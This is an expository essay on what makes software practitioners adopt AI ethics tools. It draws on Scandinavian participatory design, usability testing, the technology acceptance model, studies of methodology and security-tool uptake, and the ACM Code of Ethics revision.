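# Participatory design, usability and the ethics tools that AI engineers use

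## Participatory design, usability testing and the predictions they make

Ethics tools for artificial intelligence are checklists, software libraries, document templates, guidebooks and workshops that help the people who build AI systems to apply ethical principles at work. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) counted 938 tools on 17 July 2025 in a catalogue maintained by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. They also report more than 80 AI ethics frameworks since 2016. There is much less evidence that engineers use these tools and frameworks.

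An ethics code is a published statement of principles that a profession or organisation asks its members to follow. For example, the Code of Ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society of computing professionals, includes the principle of avoiding harm. An ethics tool relates more directly to daily work. A data scientist can use Fairlearn, an open-source software library that began at Microsoft, to check whether a loan model turns down creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. Most ethics tools are meant for "practitioners", the term researchers use for the engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers who build AI systems for a living.

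Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, searched for such tools in late 2022 and listed 243. They removed those that were no longer online and those that practitioners could not use directly, such as abstract frameworks and bare mathematical methods. From the remaining 145, they chose 27 for close study. They tried to choose widely adopted tools, but no public usage figures existed, so they relied on academic citations, copies of the code made by other developers, integration into commercial platforms and signs of adoption in industry. Eight of the 27 showed signs of industry adoption. For seven, they found no evidence of use, though some of these may have had users inside companies, which seldom publish which tools their staff use.

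The situation has improved since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. In the earlier studies, many participants had never heard of the tools that researchers showed them. In studies from 2023 onwards, many already used toolkits, guidelines or documentation templates and had adapted them to their own purposes. This evidence is mostly what practitioners told researchers (106 of the studies used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments), but it is consistent enough to shift the question to why practitioners use some ethics tools in their ordinary work and not others.

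One popular answer comes from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) blamed slow uptake on overly abstract language, poor accessibility and too little practical guidance. So they developed an open-source tool with industry practitioners, matched it to how software teams already work, and tried it in a proof-of-concept study in the American self-driving car industry. Their approach draws on older work in participatory design, which concerns who takes part in designing something, and usability testing, which checks whether people can use the result.

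### The Scandinavian union projects

Participatory design is a tradition in which the people who will use or live with a system share in decisions about its design. It grew out of trade union politics in the early 1970s, when employers in Norway, Sweden and Denmark were introducing computers to plan and control work and the unions wanted a say in how they did it.

The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, the largest union in Norway, decided in 1970 to start its own research. The computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked on the project with Olav Terje Bergo. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Terje Bergo, 1975) described it as the first major research project in Norway that a union had conducted without the employers. The original plan was conventional, with two researchers and two union officials studying some computer systems and surveying the union's goals, while local branches at four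 workplaces served as reference groups. Ehn's *Scandinavian Design* recounts that the union members could not apply the findings to their daily work in the factories, and that the researchers then reversed the roles. The local branches chose the problems, and the researchers assisted them. Groups of union members met at least twice a week for two or three hours and did homework between meetings.

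*Participatory Design that Matters* (Bødker and Kyng, 2018) gives examples of what came to light at one of the factories. A new production planning system would inevitably have led to more overtime, and its shop-floor terminals let workers enter data but not look anything up. The project's best-known results were contracts, a local "data agreement" in 1974 and a national one in 1975. They obliged management to tell shop stewards about planned computer systems before putting decisions into effect, to do so in language that non-specialists could understand, and to give them access to the documentation. Workers elected a new kind of representative, the data shop steward, to use these rights.

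DEMOS, a Swedish project that began in 1975 and ran for about four years, applied the same approach at a newspaper, a metal factory, a department store and a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. At the repair shop, the State Railways wanted to introduce ISA-KLAR, a planning system that would break maintenance into timed steps as small as removing a cotter pin and give workers the sequence. Management invited participation. Each of its project groups had at least one union representative, and the groups interviewed workers about how they did their jobs. But after two years the union was dissatisfied with how little influence and information it had.

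In March 1976 the union set up its own investigation, with 14 participants, and asked the DEMOS researchers to check the timings in the system. After discussion, the union and the researchers agreed that the timings mattered much less than the prospect that ISA-KLAR would take the skill out of the work. The union demanded a halt until it had an agreement on how management would design and use the system. Management officially accepted and appointed new planning groups, in which the repair workers did the design in practice. They proposed that everyone learn the whole repair cycle and that work teams plan their own work. The union later demanded, among other things, money for a parallel investigation whenever management planned a new system, with the cost counted as part of the investment.

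Ehn, who took part in the research, concluded that a participatory design process is not enough to democratise work. At Örebro the workers had seats in the design groups from the start, but these gave them little influence. Their influence grew once they had their own source of expertise and a union that could refuse. It is hard to say how much of the change lasted because of DEMOS. A 1988 report attributed the good relations at the repair shop partly to the union's work and the agreement, and partly to a new managing director who happened to hold similar views.

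Unions could negotiate over how employers introduced a system, but the systems on the market left little room for alternatives. The third project, UTOPIA, therefore set out to design a new system for page make-up and image processing at newspapers. It started in 1981 under Ehn's leadership. *Co-operative Design* (Bødker, Ehn and colleagues) lists the participants as five members of the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers from three Swedish and Danish institutions. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011) puts the total at about fifteen people and reports that the project had public research money and the backing of unions that represented some 120,000 printers, typographers and other skilled workers.

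The researchers first tried to discuss the new system with the typographers using diagrams of data flows, but made no progress. They did better with mock-ups, which are rough models with few or no working parts. They made mice out of wood and menus out of paper, and put sequences of slides on the wall to imitate a changing screen. The most famous mock-up was an empty cardboard box with "desktop laser printer" written on top. In 1982 such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories and the typographers had never heard of them, but the box reminded them of the proof machine from the days of lead type, and they could imagine what a new version would do for them. Sitting at a mock-up of a workstation, a typographer could tell the designers that the screen was too small for a full page spread. He could also show them what he meant by "crop" by cropping a picture. According to Ehn,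 this worked because much of a craft consists of things people can do and recognise but cannot write into a specification.

The journalist Robert Jungk developed future workshops, another method that people associate with the tradition, outside it in the 1970s. Participedia's *Future Workshop* describes three stages, in which participants criticise the present situation, imagine solutions, and then work out how to put them into practice. Ehn and his colleagues took up the method, along with role play and organisational games, in the projects that followed UTOPIA. They did so partly because most users found design work boring, sometimes so boring that they stopped coming.

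UTOPIA made participatory design famous and its methods spread around the world, but the product failed, so the project is poor evidence that participation leads to adoption. Several newspapers tried the system, but the supplier ran short of capital before it could finish a version for the market and sold the rights. The project left the unions with a list of requirements that they used in local negotiations. Lundin mentions an observer who noted in 1990 that graphic workers in Sweden had kept their occupation far better than those in English-speaking countries. However, Sweden also had stronger unions, more favourable labour law and a state that paid for this kind of research, and nobody has separated the effects of these from those of the design work.

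### From workers' power to co-design

Ehn's account contains two arguments for participation. The political argument is that people have a right to influence the technology that governs their working lives. The technical argument is that skilled users know things that designers do not, and that products are better when they contribute. The founders combined the two arguments, and they openly took the workers' side in what they saw as a conflict of interests with management.

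The technical argument spread much further than the political one. Bødker and Kyng write that the tools and techniques survived and developed, while the idea of promoting democracy with a strong partner was largely forgotten as the unions grew weaker. In 2000, Bødker and colleagues wrote that they had become more designers than politicians. Bannon, Bardzell and Bødker report in *Reimagining participatory design* a widespread feeling among researchers that the field has lost some of its clarity and identity.

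Much of what is now called co-design keeps only the technical half of participatory design. A team designs a tool in sessions with its intended users, listens to them, shows them prototypes and revises, but the users need not have any power to decide. In the Norwegian project the union branches picked the problems, and at Örebro the union could hold up the system. A typical co-design participant gives an opinion in a workshop, and the sponsor makes the decisions. This may be adequate for someone who only wants a better checklist.

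Another difference is that the users of an ethics tool may not be the people with something to lose. The typographers in UTOPIA were both the future users of the system and the people whose jobs were at stake. Data scientists use a fairness library, but the people with something to lose are loan applicants who will never see it. A company could co-design such a library with fifty of its engineers without hearing from anyone the model might refuse a loan. The "affected people" of an AI system are those it acts on, whether or not they use it or have any say in it. Usability research has traditionally had little to do with them.

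### How researchers establish usability

ISO 9241-11, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization first published in 1998 and revised in 2018, defines usability as the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals with a system, product or service effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely people reach the goal, efficiency is how much time, effort and other resources they use to reach it, and satisfaction covers how well the experience meets their needs and expectations. Usability under this definition depends on the user, the goal and the context, although people often talk about it as a fixed property of a product. The same fairness library may be highly usable for a statistician with a free afternoon and close to unusable for a product manager an hour before a launch meeting.

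In a think-aloud test, a researcher gives someone a realistic task and asks them to say what they are thinking. The researcher stays quiet, except for an occasional reminder to keep talking, and notes where the person hesitates, guesses or misreads something. Psychologists used such spoken reports to study problem solving, and Clayton Lewis brought the method to the design of computer interfaces at IBM in 1982. The method is useful because it exposes misunderstandings that the user never notices. For example, a data scientist may finish a fairness analysis and be pleased with it, even though what they said while working showed that they had mistaken one measure of fairness for another.

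In heuristic evaluation, a few specialists assess an interface without involving users. Each separately compares it with a short list of established rules of thumb, such as keeping users informed about what the system is doing and writing error messages in plain language, and they then pool the problems they find. Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich introduced the method in 1990. In their experiments, a single evaluator found on average only 20 to 51 per cent of the known problems, depending on the interface, which is why evaluators work in groups. The method is cheap and quick, but it depends on the specialists' guesses about what will trouble users, and specialists in interface design who evaluate an ethics tool may know very little about fairness.

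The third common instrument is a questionnaire. John Brooke devised the System Usability Scale at Digital Equipment Corporation in 1986 for people to complete in a couple of minutes after trying a product. Respondents rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, for example that the system was easy to use, and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, for example that it was unnecessarily complex. The researcher subtracts 1 from each odd-numbered rating and subtracts each even-numbered rating from 5, so that every item contributes 0 to 4 points and a higher number is always better. The researcher then multiplies the sum, which can reach 40, by 2.5 to give a score from 0 to 100.

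Suppose a respondent rates every odd item 4 and every even item 2. Each odd item contributes 4 − 1 = 3 points and each even item 5 − 2 = 3 points, so the score is

(5 × 3 + 5 × 3) × 2.5 = 75.

Someone who answered 3 throughout would score 50. The scores look like percentages, but they aren't. The average product in large collections of published scores gets about 70, so 75 is a little better than average and 50 is poor. The scale also records only what people felt and doesn't show what to fix. One of its statements, that the respondent would like to use the system frequently, fits ethics tools poorly, because an engineer who completes a risk form twice a year could find the form clear and still disagree with the statement.

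All three methods usually take place away from the job. In the early 1990s, Bødker and colleagues worked with the first three Danish companies that set up usability laboratories, and found that all three wanted to move from the laboratory into the field. Designers, usability specialists and users did not cooperate enough in the laboratory, and tests that judged finished work had little influence on the design.

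### Davis's technology acceptance model

Usability research shows whether people can use a system, but not whether they will choose to. The most influential explanation of that choice is the technology acceptance model, which the information systems researcher Fred Davis published in 1989. In the model, two beliefs shape a person's intention to use a system, and that intention leads to use. Perceived usefulness is the degree to which the person believes the system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use is the degree to which they believe using it would be free of effort. Ease of use also has an indirect effect, because a system that takes less effort leaves people more time to benefit from it and so seems more useful.

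Davis tested questionnaires for the two beliefs on 152 users of four programs. Among office users, usefulness correlated with reported current use at 0.63 and ease of use at 0.45. Among business students who had just tried two graphics programs, the correlations with their own predicted use were 0.85 and 0.59. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) When Davis analysed the beliefs together, usefulness accounted for most of the relation with use, and ease of use seemed to affect use largely by making programs seem more useful. People will tolerate an awkward program if it does something they need, but ease of use won't persuade them to use one that doesn't. The correlations are probably somewhat too high, since the same people reported both their beliefs and their use.

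In a companion study published the same year, Davis, Richard Bagozzi and Paul Warshaw followed 107 business students who were introduced to a word processor. The students' intentions to use it, measured after a one-hour introduction, correlated with their use 14 weeks later at only 0.35. Workshops and laboratory sessions capture first impressions of a tool, which only modestly predict how people will use it three months later.

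Davis's model fits ethics tools poorly because it defines usefulness by the user's own job performance. A fairness check mainly benefits people outside the company, and it may slow down the work the company rewards the engineer for. Under Davis's definition, such a tool could be pleasant to use and still have low perceived usefulness, unless someone made fairness part of the job. Researchers have since tested the model on software developers, with mixed results.

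### Three predictions and a rival

Together, these traditions lead to three predictions about ethics tools. Adoption here means use in ordinary work, when no researcher has asked for it.

1. **Ease of use:** practitioners adopt a tool more when it is easier to use.
2. **Participation:** practitioners adopt a tool more when its intended users helped to design it.
3. **Workflow fit:** practitioners adopt a tool more when it requires them to change less about how they already work.

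The first follows from Davis and from the practice of usability testing. It is somewhat plausible for ethics tools in particular. Deng and colleagues cite several interview studies in which practitioners wanted to use fairness toolkits but struggled because they did not understand the differences between the available measures. The second is the technical argument for participatory design. Many tool builders take the third for granted. Berman and colleagues found that developers of quite different tools listed integration into existing workflows as a design requirement, reasoning that practitioners are busy and will not stop to read a manual.

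The rival prediction is that these qualities of the tool matter less than the circumstances of its potential users. Practitioners use a tool when a manager, customer, platform or law requires it (a mandate), when they have time for it, and when colleagues use it and can help. On this view, a team will fill in a clumsy form that is required before launch but not an elegant one that nobody asks for.

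Practitioners' reports give the rival explanation a good deal of support. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often do not prioritize responsible-AI work over other AI development. Some of the recent growth in adoption also seems to come from mandates, since companies have turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and, in a few cases, made good documentation part of staff assessments. But the number of studies that mention an obstacle does not measure how large it is, and people who have not used a tool may find it more comfortable to blame the company than to admit that they found the tool too hard to use.

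Later work added other people's expectations to the acceptance model. In the word-processor study, what students thought others expected of them had no effect on their intentions to use the software. In 2000, Viswanath Venkatesh and Davis studied workers in four organisations and found that such expectations raised intentions where use was compulsory, at least until people had experience of the system, but had no direct effect where use was voluntary.

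Real cases seldom separate these predictions. A checklist that a team designs with its users will probably also be easier to use and fit their workflow better, so its success would not show whether participation, ease of use or fit was responsible. Managers at a company that pays for co-design are also likely to want the result used. The most informative cases are difficult tools that many people use and easy, carefully co-designed tools that people don't use.

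### Usability, adoption and effect on practice

Knowing whether people have adopted a tool is not enough to tell whether it does any good. For example, a template for documenting a dataset is meant to stop people from training models on unsuitable data. It is usable if data scientists can fill it in correctly without much trouble. It is adopted if they fill it in on real projects when no researcher has asked them to. It has an effect on practice if it leads somebody to decide against a dataset or change a product.

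Each of these needs its own kind of evidence. An afternoon of think-aloud tests can establish the first. The second requires records of ordinary work over months. The third requires some way to tell what the team would have done without the template, such as a comparison with similar teams that did not have it. Most of the evaluations that Berman and colleagues examined addressed usability, typically with one person at a computer. Such a session leaves out the manager, so a data scientist may find the template easy to use in the test but never get permission to spend work hours on it.

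A tool can also count as successfully adopted because people use it regularly, yet fail to serve its purpose or even work against it. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked results that justified their model.

The aims conflict most over workflow fit. Many ethics tools were created because their makers believe the usual way of building AI overlooks people it can harm. Some are meant to interrupt that routine and make a team stop and think. Berman and colleagues point out that such a tool may be effective only if existing ways of working change. A template that fits easily into the routine may attract more users for that reason but change fewer decisions.

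## Programming methods and security tools: what made developers use them

Software companies were trying to change how programmers work long before anyone asked programmers to think about AI ethics, and they often failed. According to *Resistance Is Futile*, a University of Arkansas news release from the early 2000s, only about half of the companies that developed software used a formal methodology (a prescribed way of running a project, with set steps, documents and reviews), because introducing one was so difficult. Few developers object to methodologies on moral grounds, so this figure shows roughly how often they pass over something new for ordinary reasons. An ethics checklist that half of all teams ignore may therefore be doing no worse than the average new method.

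### A compulsory methodology at an American firm

The news release describes *Explaining Software Developer Acceptance of Methodologies*, a 2002 study by Cynthia Riemenschneider, Bill Hardgrave and Fred Davis, the originator of the technology acceptance model. The information systems department of a Fortune 1000 company had worked without a prescribed process and was introducing a methodology made specially for the firm. The developers attended a presentation, trained for six weeks and then received written instructions to start using the methodology. Six weeks later, 128 of them filled in a questionnaire about whether they intended to use it.

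The researchers used the answers to compare five models of why people take up new technology. Davis's original model contains only usefulness and ease of use. An extended version, TAM2, adds other people's opinions and whether use is voluntary. Perceived Characteristics of Innovating, from research on how new practices spread, includes compatibility, which is much the same as workflow fit. The theory of planned behaviour, from social psychology, adds how much control people feel they have over what they do. The Model of Personal Computer Utilization includes the complexity of the technology and how well it suits the job.

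No single model contained everything that mattered. Usefulness was the most important factor. Developers also had stronger intentions to use the methodology if they felt that the company required it, if it was compatible with how they worked, and if their coworkers and supervisors approved of it. The university's summary also lists complexity, which is roughly the opposite of ease of use. However, Hardgrave, Davis and Riemenschneider (2003), in *Investigating Determinants of Software Developers' Intentions to Follow Methodologies*, found only four direct influences on intention, namely usefulness, social pressure, compatibility and mandate. Ease of use was not among them. (The two papers probably draw on the same firm, so they don't count as independent confirmation of each other.)

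Hardgrave and colleagues point out that this pattern differs from what researchers usually find about software tools. That makes sense, since one person can pick up a tool alone, while a methodology changes how a whole team works. Colleagues and existing habits should therefore matter more for a checklist that a team has to complete before launch, which is more like a methodology, than for a fairness library, which is more like a tool.

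The mandate had the weakest direct influence of the four, and the researchers concluded that a mandate is not enough to make developers keep using a methodology. But everyone in the 2002 study had received the same written instructions, so the researchers could only compare developers who felt more obliged with those who felt less obliged. They could not tell how many would have used the methodology without being told to. A mandate could therefore explain much of the difference in use between companies, even if it explains little of the difference between colleagues.

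The finding about usefulness is bad news for ethics tools, which mostly benefit people other than the user. Hardgrave explained that a methodology may make the firm more productive in the long term without making the individual developer more productive in the short term. If pay depends on individual performance, adopting the methodology isn't in the developer's interest. "Positive consequences for the organization cannot offset negative consequences for the individual," he said. The researchers advised aligning performance measures and rewards with the methodology, and the same advice could also apply to ethics tools.

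The doctoral dissertation *Explaining Developer Attitude Toward Using Formalized Commercial Methodologies* suggests that Davis's definition of usefulness may also be too narrow for methodologies. An engineer who cares about the people a loan model turns down may find a fairness check useful in a way that Davis's questions would not measure. But a company that relies on this kind of usefulness will mostly reach the engineers who already care.

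### Reported use and recorded use

These studies measured what developers said they intended to do. Hardgrave and Johnson's *Toward an information systems development acceptance model* surveyed 150 experienced developers about object-oriented development, which organises programs around units that combine data with the operations on it. Their model explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in developers' acceptance of it. But the same developers reported both their beliefs and their acceptance, which tends to inflate such figures and probably did so in Davis's early tests.

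A simple example shows how. Let *B* be what someone really believes about a tool's usefulness and *U* how much they really use it. Suppose that the person's general mood about the tool, *e*, leaks into both answers, so that they report *B* + *e* and *U* + *e*. Suppose also that *B*, *U* and *e* are all unrelated to each other, with variances of 3, 3 and 1. The only thing the two answers have in common is *e*, so the correlation between them is

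1 / (3 + 1) = 0.25.

The true correlation between belief and use is zero. A researcher who had only the questionnaire results would see a modest correlation and might advise the company to improve the tool's image.

Memory is also unreliable. Few people count how often they open a program, so they estimate, and someone who likes it will probably estimate high. People whose boss has ordered everyone to use it also have a reason to exaggerate. Computer logs avoid these problems, but a log may record that a fairness check ran every night without showing whether anyone read the results.

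In 1995, Detmar Straub and colleagues compared self-reported and computer-recorded use of a voice mail system. Users' beliefs about its usefulness and ease of use were clearly related to how much they said they used it, but much less to how much use the computer recorded. *Does the Technology Acceptance Model predict Actual Use?* (Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 79 studies that had tested the model against actual use, either self-reported or recorded by a system. People's intentions to use a technology were likely to be correlated with their use of it, but their beliefs about its usefulness and ease of use were less likely to be. Turner and colleagues warned against relying on the model outside the settings where researchers have validated it.

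One weakness of counting results this way is that a small study can easily miss a real relation and still count as a failure. A correlation can also be real but of little practical help. Squaring the 0.35 correlation from the word-processor study gives 0.12, so the students' first intentions accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in their later use.

### Systems that users helped to design

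Research on participation in design is older and more extensive, and its findings have become more favourable over time. Ives and Olson (1984), in *User Involvement and MIS Success*, reviewed 22 studies of management information systems, the software organisations use to run their operations. They judged much of the research to be poorly grounded in theory and methodologically flawed, and concluded that nobody had convincingly demonstrated the benefits of involving users. Only 36 per cent of the studies had positive results. A 1995 follow-up by Angèle Cavaye covered 19 more studies and found positive results in 37 per cent of them.

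The figure is nearly twice as high in the most thorough later review, Bano and Zowghi's *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (2014), which collected 87 empirical studies from 1980 to 2012. Its abstract counts 52 as positive, 12 as negative and 23 as uncertain, but the body of the paper gives 59, 7 and 21, as does their earlier conference paper, *User involvement in software development and system success*. The positive share is 60 per cent by the first count and 68 per cent by the second. Either way, most of the studies support involving users, but a large minority don't.

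The studies measure success in different ways. Bano and Zowghi found that user satisfaction was the most common benefit, reported in 23 studies, while 14 reported more use of the system. The results also depend on the research method. About two thirds of the surveys were positive (31 of 46), compared with about 40 per cent of the case studies. Surveys mostly collect opinions, and people who helped design a system may praise it whether or not they use it. A researcher who spends months at a company has more chances to notice that the system is not being used.

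Meta-analyses combine effect sizes from different studies instead of counting how many studies were positive. *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (Jun He and William King, 2008) combined 82 studies and described participation as "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". Participation did more for attitudes and behaviour, including satisfaction, intentions and use, than for productivity. An earlier meta-analysis of 25 studies, *The effect of user engagement on system success* (Hwang and Thorn, 1999), found that participation correlated moderately with use of the system but hardly at all with the system's impact on individuals.

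Abelein and Paech (2013), in *Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success*, also found mostly positive correlations. But their review shares 41 papers with Bano and Zowghi's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

It is hard to tell how much of this is cause and effect. Projects that involve users may also have more time, money and management support. Keen users are more likely to volunteer. People who like the finished system may remember having more influence on it than they had. The correlations could also be too low, because managers may try harder to involve users when a project is complicated and more likely to fail.

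Hwang and Thorn found that success generally correlated more strongly with "user involvement" than with participation. In this literature, involvement often means that a person regards the system as important and relevant to them, whether or not they attended any meetings. Participation might create that feeling, but people who already have it are also more likely to turn up. This self-selection is a particular problem with ethics tools, because engineers who give up an afternoon to co-design a fairness checklist would probably have used one anyway.

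Randomised experiments would help to settle the matter, but few exist. In one, reported in *Effects of the User Participation Process and Task Meaningfulness* (1997), James Hunton and Kenneth Price randomly gave 144 data-entry clerks different amounts of say in the design of a payroll screen. The clerks with more say were more satisfied and did better work. Hunton's university concluded in 2014 that he had fabricated data in two later papers, and journals have since retracted more than thirty of his articles. The payroll experiment was not in either of those two papers, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on it.

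Many of the studies also combine very different kinds of participation. Ives and Olson proposed a scale that runs from no involvement, through "symbolic" involvement, where designers ask users for their views and then ignore them, to strong control, where users may pay for the development from their own budgets. Most co-design of ethics tools is near the middle of this scale, at what they called involvement by advice. Bano and Zowghi found no accepted answer to how much involvement works best, or at what stage. They did find that involvement can cause problems. Seven of the studies reported misunderstandings between users and developers, and one reported that users came to dislike a system after the developers ignored their feedback.

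He and King suggest that participation works in two ways, and that a project should choose between them according to its goal. It can make future users feel that the system is theirs, which helps with acceptance. It can also teach developers things that only users know, which helps with productivity. An ethics tool for general release gains little from the first effect. The payroll clerks were designing a screen they might soon use themselves. When a company designs a toolkit with fifty practitioners and then publishes it, the toolkit will mostly go to people who had no part in the design. They may benefit from what the fifty taught the designers, but have no reason to feel that the toolkit is theirs. Participation has had its larger effects on attitudes and behaviour, so the general literature probably overstates what co-design can do for the adoption of such a toolkit.

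### Security tools

Security tools are the closest parallel to ethics tools in ordinary software engineering. Many search code for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The developer does the extra work, but most of the benefit goes to the company and to customers whose data would otherwise be at risk. If the tool works, no breach occurs, so the developer seldom gets credit.

Shundan Xiao, Jim Witschey and Emerson Murphy-Hill interviewed 42 professional developers in 2014 to find out how security tools spread. Whether developers used a tool depended on the people around them and on how they heard about it. Some of them trusted developers with strong online reputations as much as they trusted their own colleagues.

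Witschey and colleagues followed this up in 2015 with a survey of developers from 14 companies and five mailing lists, and identified 39 predictors of security tool use. Developers who thought security was important were more likely to use the tools, but the strongest predictor was whether they could see their peers using them. This suggests that having a few engineers use a fairness tool where their colleagues can see may do more to get others to use it than training meant to convince engineers that fairness matters.

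The survey can't establish that, though. A developer who sees colleagues using a security tool probably works at a company that has bought one, has set aside time for it, and may require it. Seeing colleagues use it might be a sign of these conditions and have little effect of its own. Even so, a tool with few users has a problem that better design won't solve, which is that hardly anyone sees it in use.

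Ease of use matters for tools that check code. In 2013, Brittany Johnson and colleagues interviewed 20 developers about static analysis tools, which look for errors in a program without running it. All 20 thought the tools were beneficial, but false alarms and the way the tools presented their warnings were among the things that put them off.

The most striking evidence that developers use tools that fit their workflow comes from Facebook. Dino Distefano and colleagues described in 2019 how the company introduced Infer, a static analysis tool that looks for errors such as those that make an app crash. At first Infer ran overnight, and the team assigned the likely errors it found to developers, who fixed almost none of them. The team then had Infer post its warnings as comments during code review, when another programmer checks a change before it goes into the product, and developers fixed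 about 70 per cent. The analysis and its proportion of false alarms had not changed.

This evidence is unusually good because it concerns what developers did to the code rather than what they said about the tool. Distefano and colleagues thought the timing made the difference. During code review the developer still has the change in mind, while a later warning means stopping other work and remembering how the old code was supposed to work. The warning also goes to the right person. But the reviewer could now see the warning too, so a developer who ignored it did so in front of a colleague. This was not a controlled experiment, though it is hard to think of another explanation for the rate rising from nearly zero to 70 per cent.

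An ethics tool could copy this only in part. Infer points to a line of code that the developer can correct in a few minutes, but a warning that a loan model treats women worse than men may require new data or a decision the developer has no authority to make.

### AI coding tools

AI coding tools show how quickly developers adopt something that benefits them, and no ethics tool is nearly as widely used. In a 2025 survey of more than 49,000 people by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84 per cent of developers used AI tools in their work or planned to, up from 76 per cent a year earlier. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, cite this figure and another 2025 report in which 90 per cent of respondents used AI at work.

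Daniel Russo studied the early stage of this process in a 2024 paper. He collected the views of 100 software engineers, built a model from them, and tested it with a survey of 183 others. Compatibility with existing workflows was the main driver of adoption. Usefulness, social factors and a liking for new things mattered less than he had expected. In the methodology study, usefulness came first, but the two findings may be closer than they appear, since an assistant that completes a line of code inside the editor is useful largely because the programmer doesn't have to do anything differently.

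The later history of these tools suggests that developers will adopt a tool even if it doesn't fit their existing workflow. Newer tools write whole features, and Alami and colleagues describe research in which developers' work shifts from writing code to directing, checking and correcting what the AI produces. Adoption kept rising despite this large change. Developers seem willing to accept a lot of disruption if they expect to gain enough from it, or if their employer insists.

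Alami and colleagues also studied the effects of insistence, interviewing 21 people at a large Danish software company one year after it began introducing AI tools. The company had promoted the tools heavily, appointed "AI ambassadors" among the staff, and published a "maturity model" for people to rate their own use. Hardly anyone opposed the tools. Where use remained limited, the main reasons were compliance rules, tools that suited some roles better than others, and the demands of people's normal work. Encouragement from management and colleagues did not remove these obstacles, and the pressure made some of the staff's worries worse, including worries about being accountable for code they had not written.

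There is also new evidence about guidelines, which are closer to ethics tools. In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) asked 860 Microsoft developers where they did and didn't want AI in their work, and turned the answers into 35 guidelines for using it responsibly. A year later, 258 other developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer rated the guidelines. These developers found them clear in 92 per cent of ratings and relevant to their work in 91 per cent, and wanted to adopt them in 89 per cent.

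These are excellent scores for advice that came from developers, but they leave out the "unsure" answers, and only about 8 per cent of the Microsoft developers invited to the second survey responded. Nobody rated guidelines written without developers, so the study can't show that developers' contribution raised the scores. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have endorsed guidelines they would not keep up in daily work.

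### The size of the advantage

Workflow fit has the most support in the general literature. It predicted intentions in the methodology study and in Russo's survey, and at Facebook it seems to have changed what developers did. Ease of use has much weaker support as a reason for adoption, although a tool that is hard enough to use will put people off. The rival explanation also has fairly good support, especially the part about colleagues. The effect of mandates is harder to judge because researchers have mostly compared people within a single company.

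If participation is "minimally-to-moderately beneficial", its correlation with adoption would be roughly 0.1 to 0.3, since a common convention treats 0.1 as small and 0.3 as moderate. If half of a large group of tools were co-designed and developers adopted half of the whole group, the correlation would equal the difference in adoption rates between the co-designed tools and the others. At 0.1, developers would adopt 55 per cent of the co-designed tools and 45 per cent of the others. At 0.3, they would adopt 65 per cent and 35 per cent.

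So even if the whole correlation were causal, developers would still ignore between 35 and 45 per cent of the co-designed tools. The advantage of co-design is probably smaller for ethics tools, because most of their users did not take part in the design and most of the benefit goes to someone else. Whether developers use a single co-designed ethics tool is therefore only weak evidence for or against co-design. A researcher would need about 40 tools of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the larger difference at the usual level of statistical significance, and nearly 400 of each to have the same chance of detecting the smaller one.

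## The ACM Code of Ethics and the experiment that tested it

The ACM Code of Ethics is one of the few ethics codes for software developers that researchers have tested in a randomised experiment. ACM revised it over three rounds of comments from the people expected to follow it, so it is somewhat relevant to whether participation helps. But it is an awkward test case, because developers don't have to open it at any stage of a software project.

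### What the Code asks and whom it binds

ACM adopted its first code in 1972, replaced it in 1992 and updated it in 2018. The booklet for the current version (ACM, 2018) contains 25 principles and some worked case studies. The general principles include avoiding harm, being honest and respecting privacy. The rest cover professional work, leadership and compliance. Some of the guidance is fairly specific; for example, developers should collect only the personal information necessary and take "extraordinary care" over risks in machine learning systems. They may also have to blow the whistle if their leaders do not act on a risk of harm.

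Nearly all of the Code uses the word "should" rather than "must". The task force that wrote the update explained in *ACM Code of Ethics* (Communications of the ACM, 2018) that principles can conflict, and a developer who "must" follow two conflicting principles will violate the Code whatever they do. When principles conflict, the public good has priority, but the developer still has to work out what that means in each case.

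The Code addresses everyone who works in computing, including students, but only ACM members commit themselves to it. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) put the membership at nearly 100,000. Under the enforcement procedure in place in 2022, people could file a complaint against a member, normally within 180 days. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. If a member contested a penalty before the full ACM Council, it stood only if three quarters of all Council members voted for it. ACM keeps the proceedings largely confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often it punishes members for harmful software. In most countries programmers don't need a licence, so an expelled member can keep working.

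### The 2018 revision

In September 2016, ACM (2016) asked its members to help with the revision by contributing what they knew about changes in technology and society. The task force would write the text. According to Communications of the ACM's *Making a Positive Impact* (2016), it would consist of experts in fields such as ethics codes, public policy, law and philosophy. The task force published three drafts and collected comments through a discussion website, email, an online survey of members, and workshops and focus groups at a computer ethics conference and a computing education conference.

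The task force changed the text in response to the comments. The first draft told professionals not to "discriminate unfairly". Critics saw a loophole for people who wanted to justify discrimination, so the task force restored the 1992 wording. It also added a principle about retiring old systems with care, after commenters pointed out that some users still depend on software its makers no longer want to support.

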